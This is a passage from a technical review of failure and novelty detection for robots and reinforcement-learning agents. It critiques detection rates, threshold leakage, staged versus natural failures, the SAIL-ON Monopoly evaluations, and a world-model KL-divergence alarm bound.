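The fixed camera's average detection rate combines two extremes. It caught all 80 failures that involved blood on the lens or the tissue task, but missed all 80 in four other modes: loosely held needles, loosely held rings, dropped rings and rings not lined up with the post. A team that tested only the first group would have measured a perfect detection rate.

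Successful runs would not have revealed this problem. The fixed camera raised no false alarms in 80 successes and the wrist camera raised two, so by that measure the fixed camera looks slightly better. A team could avoid choosing between them by raising an alarm when either camera's score is too high. In the surgical tests, this caught 96.2% of failures and flagged only 2.5% of successes, although limiting each camera to a 5% false alarm rate guarantees only a 10% limit for the pair.

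Other scores missed different failures. With the wrist camera, logpZO detected every case of blood on the lens but none of the 20 in which the gripper drifted sideways while holding a ring. Huang and colleagues suggest that some failures are visible only in how the view changes, not in any single frame. One of FIPER's two scores, the scatter of the robot's plans, detected all 20 loosely held needles but none of the 20 needles that slipped.

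Some alarms also came late. The wrist-camera detector raised the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, but the delay was 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens and 2.3 seconds for a misaligned ring. Two seconds may be long enough to do damage in surgery, yet a detection rate counts late and early alarms equally.

### Staged failures and the robot's own

Huang and colleagues caused 230 of their failures deliberately, for instance by opening the gripper, moving the tissue or drawing blood droplets over the camera image. The other 90 happened without intervention. The wrist-camera detector missed 3 of the 230 deliberate failures (1.3%) and 11 of the 90 natural ones (12.2%).

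The counts for each failure mode suggest that the detector did better on staged failures because the researchers had not staged any misalignments. It caught grasping failures at the same rate whether they were natural (58 of 60) or staged (29 of 30). Most of the natural failures it missed were misalignments, of which it caught 21 of 30. The staged failures were therefore a fair guide to natural failures of the same kind, but gave no warning about misalignments.

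In FAIL-Detect's tests, the researchers chose the disturbances but mostly didn't script how the robot failed. A single policy for the peg task dropped the nut early, dropped it late, left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up. Such failures are better evidence about unplanned failures than staged faults are, at least for the same policy doing the same task. They still can't show what would happen after an untested disturbance.

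The choice of tasks can favour a detector too. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks the objects in a scene and compares their paths with those in successful demonstrations. This should help with failures where the movement looks normal but the result is wrong, such as a cup in the wrong place or rubbish in the wrong bin. Rolland and colleagues tested the method on two tasks of their own and four of the ten in an existing collection. They left out those with liquids or soft materials because the method needs distinct objects to track. It also records only the centre of each object, so it can't detect when an object is in the right place but facing the wrong way.

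Depending on the task, their stronger detector caught between 55% of failures (sorting waste on a conveyor belt) and 100% (sorting vegetables). These rates aren't comparable with those of the other studies, because they count steps instead of runs and come from thresholds with a very high nominal false alarm rate, 80% to 95% of runs. At those thresholds, the detector still flagged only about 10% of ordinary steps. Thresholds with a nominal rate of 5% of runs flagged between 0.2% and 3% of ordinary steps.

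All five studies also define failure by the task, so a run that causes harm may still count as a success. For example, a robot might knock over and break a glass but still fold the towel correctly. If that run is used for calibration, a high score from the accident would raise the threshold and make a similar accident less likely to trigger an alarm. A team can prevent this by reviewing its successful runs for damage and near misses before calibrating, but only if the reviewers recognise the danger.

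## Reinforcement learning agents and simulated novelties

Staging failures on a real robot is slow and sometimes breaks the robot. In a simulator, a researcher can train an agent by reinforcement learning, edit the code so that gravity is stronger or a door no longer opens, and put the agent back in. This gives researchers as many novelties as they want, but the same person often invents the novelty and builds the detector.

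### Altering the simulator after training

Sedlmeier and colleagues found no public environments that they could alter systematically, so they built two to test their uncertainty scores. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of standard control tasks and corrupted the images in visual ones. Researchers can now use ready-made tools. *NovGrid* (2022) adds novelties to MiniGrid, HackAtari alters Atari games, and the RealWorldRL Suite alters simulated robots.

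Zollicoffer and colleagues used all three. In MiniGrid, they added lava, reversed the agent's movements and made a door stay shut even when the agent had the key. They made the cars on a road invisible in one Atari game and disabled one arm of the agent's boxer in another. They gave the simulated robots longer limbs, noisier images, more friction or more damping in their joints.

Some of these changes help the agent. In a submarine game it gets unlimited oxygen, and in another game the hostile monkeys disappear. A detector gets the same credit for detecting these helpful changes as for detecting lava.

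### How knowledge of the novelties leaks

Threshold tuning is the most direct way for information about the novelties to leak into an evaluation. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their detector with two others that need a threshold, and they adjusted those thresholds to improve the results. For one of the two, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.5 in some Atari games to 7 for a walking robot. A designer with no examples of the novelties couldn't have made these adjustments, so the results probably overstate how well those two detectors would work in use.

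Researchers who know the novelties in advance may also choose a score that suits them. Zollicoffer and colleagues say they developed their methods before they identified the Atari games and simulated robots as sources of novelties. They don't say this about MiniGrid, and four of the seven researchers had also worked on *NovGrid*. There is no sign that prior knowledge of the novelties shaped the detector, but readers can't rule it out.

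Researchers also decide which novelties to report. The list of MiniGrid alterations includes a key that the agent can no longer pick up, but it is missing from the results table. The reason may be innocent, but if researchers drop a novelty after seeing how a detector handles it, the remaining results no longer show how the detector would perform on an unexpected novelty.

### Novelties made by a separate team

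One remedy is to have different people build the agents and the novelties. DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, did this in a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). The agency asked for software that generates novel situations and for systems that identify and respond to them.

One of the tests used a Monopoly simulator, described by Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. In what they call a "double-blind" design, outside teams built the players, while the evaluators wrote about 45 to 50 novelties and kept them secret. An attribute novelty changes something like a rent or a colour, a class novelty adds a new kind of object, and a representation novelty rearranges the board.

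A small change can matter a lot. In Monopoly, Boardwalk and Park Place normally share a colour, so a player must own both before building on either. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can build there immediately, but if both turn lime green, the game is essentially unchanged.

The agent plays a series of games, and from some point on, every game contains the novelty. The agent's builders don't know when the novelty will start. The agent has to signal when it is confident that something has changed, and the evaluators also record how many games it wins.

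Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report the independent evaluation of their player, which looks one move ahead and doesn't use reinforcement learning. Each trial had 100 games. A trial counted as a detection only if the player detected the novelty and had raised no false alarm before the novelty started.

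This measure is strict about false alarms. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary games, and the novelty is equally likely to start in any of the 100 games. Even if the detector catches every novelty, it will score only 63%, because an earlier false alarm spoils the other trials. Each team must also commit to a threshold before it sees the novelties.

| Novelty | Detected | Detected, best competitor | Games won | Games won, best competitor |
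| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
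| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent compares the game with a record of the rents, dice and other attributes it expects. This method suits attribute novelties, and the agent detected most of them. It missed at least about half of the other novelties.

How often the agent detected a novelty had little to do with how much the novelty hurt its play. It detected hard class novelties in almost half of the trials, but its share of wins fell from 76% to 29%. It detected hard representation novelties less often and won more games than before. Another SAIL-ON scoring scheme, in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), gives some credit for a sensible response. An agent gets 1 point for completing its mission and half a point if it understands the novelty only well enough to justify aborting.

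Secrecy reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. The Monopoly evaluators published an example novelty generator and occasionally released a few past novelties so that teams could improve. SAIL-ON also had a shared classification of novelties, which *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The teams therefore didn't know the next novelty but had a good idea of what kind it might be. Kejriwal and Thomas add that the evaluation relies on good faith, since an agent could detect a novelty from an incidental change in the software instead of from the game.

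### A change that no single step reveals

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a novelty that is hard to see at any one moment. They trained agents with random noise in their observations. At a random point in each test run, they made the noise depend on its own past:

noise now = φ × noise one step earlier + fresh noise.

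φ is 0 before the change and rises to 0.95 in the paper's illustrations, so most of each error carries over to the next step. In other tests, the noise depended on its value two steps earlier. The overall size of the noise stays the same, and each reading looks ordinary by itself. A smudge on a camera lens similarly causes the same error in frame after frame.

PEDM, the leading detector at the time, predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and treats a large error as a sign of novelty. In 18 tests with noisy observations, its average AUROC was only 0.59. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, beat it in 17 of them. DEXTER calculates many statistics over the last ten steps and gives a high score when their combination is unusual.

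The researchers chose a broad library of statistics so that DEXTER would not depend on one kind of anomaly, but the library includes measures of correlation over time, which is what they changed in their newer tests. Each detector did best on the kind of change that suited its score. On older tests that altered forces, body masses or the agent's actions, PEDM's average AUROC rose from 0.65 for minor changes to 0.93 for severe ones, while DEXTER's fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

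Nasvytis and colleagues set their alarm threshold from ordinary data alone. They keep a running total of how far each score exceeds the ordinary average, record the highest total in each held-out training episode, and choose the threshold that 1% of those highest totals exceed. But as written, the detector resets negative totals to zero during use and not during calibration. Resetting can only raise later totals, so the false alarm rate would be above 1%, and roughly 2% if the scores varied independently over a long episode.

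### Newer benchmarks

The start time of a novelty can also mislead a test. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated moon lander. Every fault started a third of the way through the run, so any score that naturally rose over time would appear to detect it. As a check, the researchers labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, and one detector still had an AUROC of 0.81. When they compared faulty and fault-free runs at the same time steps, that detector's average AUROC over the nine faults dropped from 0.90 to 0.54.

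No detector was best on every fault. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.87, but was slow to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out ordinary data, and its first alarm came an average of 272 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334. A detector based on statistics over time had an AUROC of 0.84 and raised its first alarm after an average of 49 steps. When the fault affected only one engine command, PEDM again had the highest AUROC, but it raised no alarm in time in any of the 20 runs. The detectors set their thresholds by different rules, so the faster ones may also raise more false alarms.

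In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) generate novelties for language-model agents that work through the command line. Their system, AGNI, starts from a successful run and lists what the agent took for granted, such as permission to write to a certain folder. It then breaks one of those assumptions without telling the agent. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the old solution fails and a new one works.

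All seven models did worse on the altered tasks. On the largest of three test sets, GPT-5.5 completed 97% of the original tasks and 75% of the altered ones, and the average across all seven models fell from 84% to 53%. The agents often saw evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause or revise their plan, so an alarm might not have helped much in those cases. GPT-5.5 also wrote the novelties, and AGNI discarded any that GPT-5.5 never solved, so the test excludes changes that GPT-5.5 can't handle at all.

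### A bound with no number to tune

Zollicoffer and colleagues try to avoid choosing a threshold. Their agent learns with DreamerV2, a world model (a network that predicts what the agent will observe next). DreamerV2 summarises each moment in a code, z, which it can estimate from the history of the run (h), the current image (x), or both. The researchers also run it with an empty history (h₀) to find out how much the history contributes.

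They compare these estimates using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q:

KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)).

KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 if the distributions are the same. It becomes large when P gives a high probability to something that is very unlikely under Q. It also depends on the order of the distributions. If P gives two outcomes probabilities of 90% and 10%, and Q gives them 50% each, the divergence of P from Q is 0.37, but the divergence of Q from P is 0.51.

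The detector treats an observation as ordinary as long as

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)].

Each term measures how far the full estimate, which uses both history and image, is from an estimate that uses less:

- The left-hand side compares it with the estimate from history alone. This is the surprise, or how much the image changed the prediction.
- The first term on the right compares it with the estimate from neither history nor image.
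- The last term compares it with the estimate from the image alone.

The right-hand side is therefore large when the image alone gives a much better estimate than no information. Training reduces the surprise, so the left-hand side should stay below the right-hand side in a familiar world.

Suppose an agent uses the right key on a door, and z records only whether the door is open. These probabilities are invented for illustration:

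| | Familiar: the door opens | Novel: the door stays shut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "open" from history and image | 99% | 10% |
| From history alone | 95% | 95% |
| From image alone | 90% | 1% |
| From neither | 50% | 50% |
| Surprise | 0.02 | 2.38 |
| Limit | 0.64 − 0.07 = 0.57 | 0.37 − 0.14 = 0.22 |
| Alarm? | No | Yes |

When the door stays shut, the history still predicts an open door, so the surprise rises sharply. The limit also falls in this example. If it drops below zero, the detector always raises an alarm, because the surprise can't be negative.

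### What the bound caught

The researchers compared the bound with two other detectors. RIQN (Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network) uses several networks to predict the next observation and adds up their errors over time. PP-Mare, the researchers' own simpler method, compares the image the world model predicted with the image it reconstructs after receiving the real one.

In the unaltered MiniGrid environment, the false alarm rate was at most about 1% for the bound, 3% for PP-Mare and 52% for RIQN. The bound's rate was also at most about 1% in all the unaltered Atari and robot environments. Zollicoffer and colleagues don't say whether the rate is per step or per episode. If it is per step, a much larger share of episodes would contain a false alarm.

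The AUROCs varied much more:

| Change | World-model surprise | PP-Mare | RIQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lava appears (MiniGrid) | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.760 |
| Door stays shut (MiniGrid) | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.920 |
| Boxer loses an arm (Atari) | 0.708 | 0.605 | 0.505 |
| Slightly noisy images (humanoid robot) | 0.755 | 0.363 | 0.919 |
| Much more joint damping (four-legged robot) | 0.507 | 0.415 | 0.489 |

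With lava, the world model did slightly worse than both baselines. With a smaller increase in the four-legged robot's damping, its AUROC was 0.512, so for both changes the surprise was almost no better than guessing. A world model that predicts images may get little evidence of the change when joints become harder to move.

These AUROCs test only the left-hand side of the inequality, so the delay is a better guide to how well the complete bound works. The bound raised its first alarm an average of 0.11 steps after lava came into view, which is fast enough to stop an agent before it reaches the lava. RIQN was even faster, but a detector with a 52% false alarm rate will often raise an early alarm whatever happens. The paper gives no detection rate for the bound, so we can't tell how often it failed to raise an alarm at all.

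### The door seen from the other side

Another MiniGrid test checked whether detectors were reacting to the novelty itself, since an early alarm is less impressive if something else triggered it. The researchers disabled the goal, so that reaching it no longer had any effect, and counted an alarm as correct only if the agent was interacting with this fake goal. The bound's accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.46 for PP-Mare and 0.21 for RIQN.

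The agent had learned to go from the left side of the map, through a door, to a goal on the right. It had no reason to turn round, so the world model's training data included very few views of the door from the far side. When the agent saw the door from there, the bound raised an alarm, even though the door had not changed. After the researchers trained an agent from both sides of the map, the accuracy rose to 0.91.

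The low false alarm rate could not have revealed this problem, because the researchers measured that rate with the trained agent in the original environment, where the agent rarely looked back. An agent's habits therefore determine what its ordinary data contain, and a novelty can change those habits. Once the goal stops working, for example, the agent may wander into ordinary places it has never visited.

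Whether the alarm was a mistake depends on the definition of novelty. The view was new to the agent but possible in the original environment. Stopping at an unfamiliar view may be reasonable for safety, especially if the agent has never practised acting there. But an operator who investigates the alarm will find an ordinary door and may wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that preparing the agent for this case made detection more accurate, but that their rules don't allow designers to anticipate the novelty. Broader exploration can stay within those rules, because a designer can train an agent to visit every part of a map without knowing what will change there. Visiting every part is manageable in a tiny gridworld but much harder in a city.

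### Where the assumptions go

The bound is still a threshold rule. Subtracting the limit from the surprise gives a novelty score, and the detector raises an alarm when this score is above 0. Setting the threshold at 0 doesn't require examples of hazards, which is an advantage over tuning it on the test novelties. But a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary data doesn't require them either, and it lets the designer choose the false alarm rate. The designer can combine the two ideas by calibrating the new score on held-out ordinary runs.

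The argument for 0 assumes that training has removed all surprise from the world model and that the model's probabilities are correct. Even then, the argument holds only if the image alone gives a better estimate than no information, and ordinary images sometimes don't. Suppose an agent has just opened a door, but glare makes it look shut. The full estimate might be 99% "open", while the estimate is 20% from the image alone and 50% from no information. The limit is then about −0.9, and the detector raises a false alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the bound as a useful approximation, because KL divergence doesn't behave like an ordinary distance.

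Detection also depends on the world model. In the Atari road-crossing game, the researchers adapted the bound to a transformer world model. When the cars froze, the AUROC was 0.681 with the transformer, down from 0.985 with the original model, and the average delay rose from almost nothing to 13 steps. The false alarm rate was still at most about 1%.

Like any score, the bound detects some outliers better than others. It works best on changes that make the world model's predictions wrong in a way that its encoding captures. If the model encodes lava as ordinary floor, there may be no surprise. A designer has no number to adjust in that case, but the training data and the network's design still contain an assumption about what novelty looks like.

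*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) also avoids an alarm threshold, by using novelty to choose between plans instead of to raise an alarm. A robot simulates many possible plans and adds a penalty for each unfamiliar state that a plan would lead to. The penalty steers the robot toward familiar routes, but it can still take an unfamiliar one that leads much closer to the goal.

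The designer now has to choose how much weight to give novelty. Jing and Boularias tried several weights on three simulated tasks and measured how far each result was from the goal. The best weight was 0.125 for moving a rope and 0.25 for moving cloth or a pile of particles. For the particles, a weight of 0.125 gave a worse result than ignoring novelty. They compared the weights by task success, so the results don't show which weight would keep a robot out of lava.
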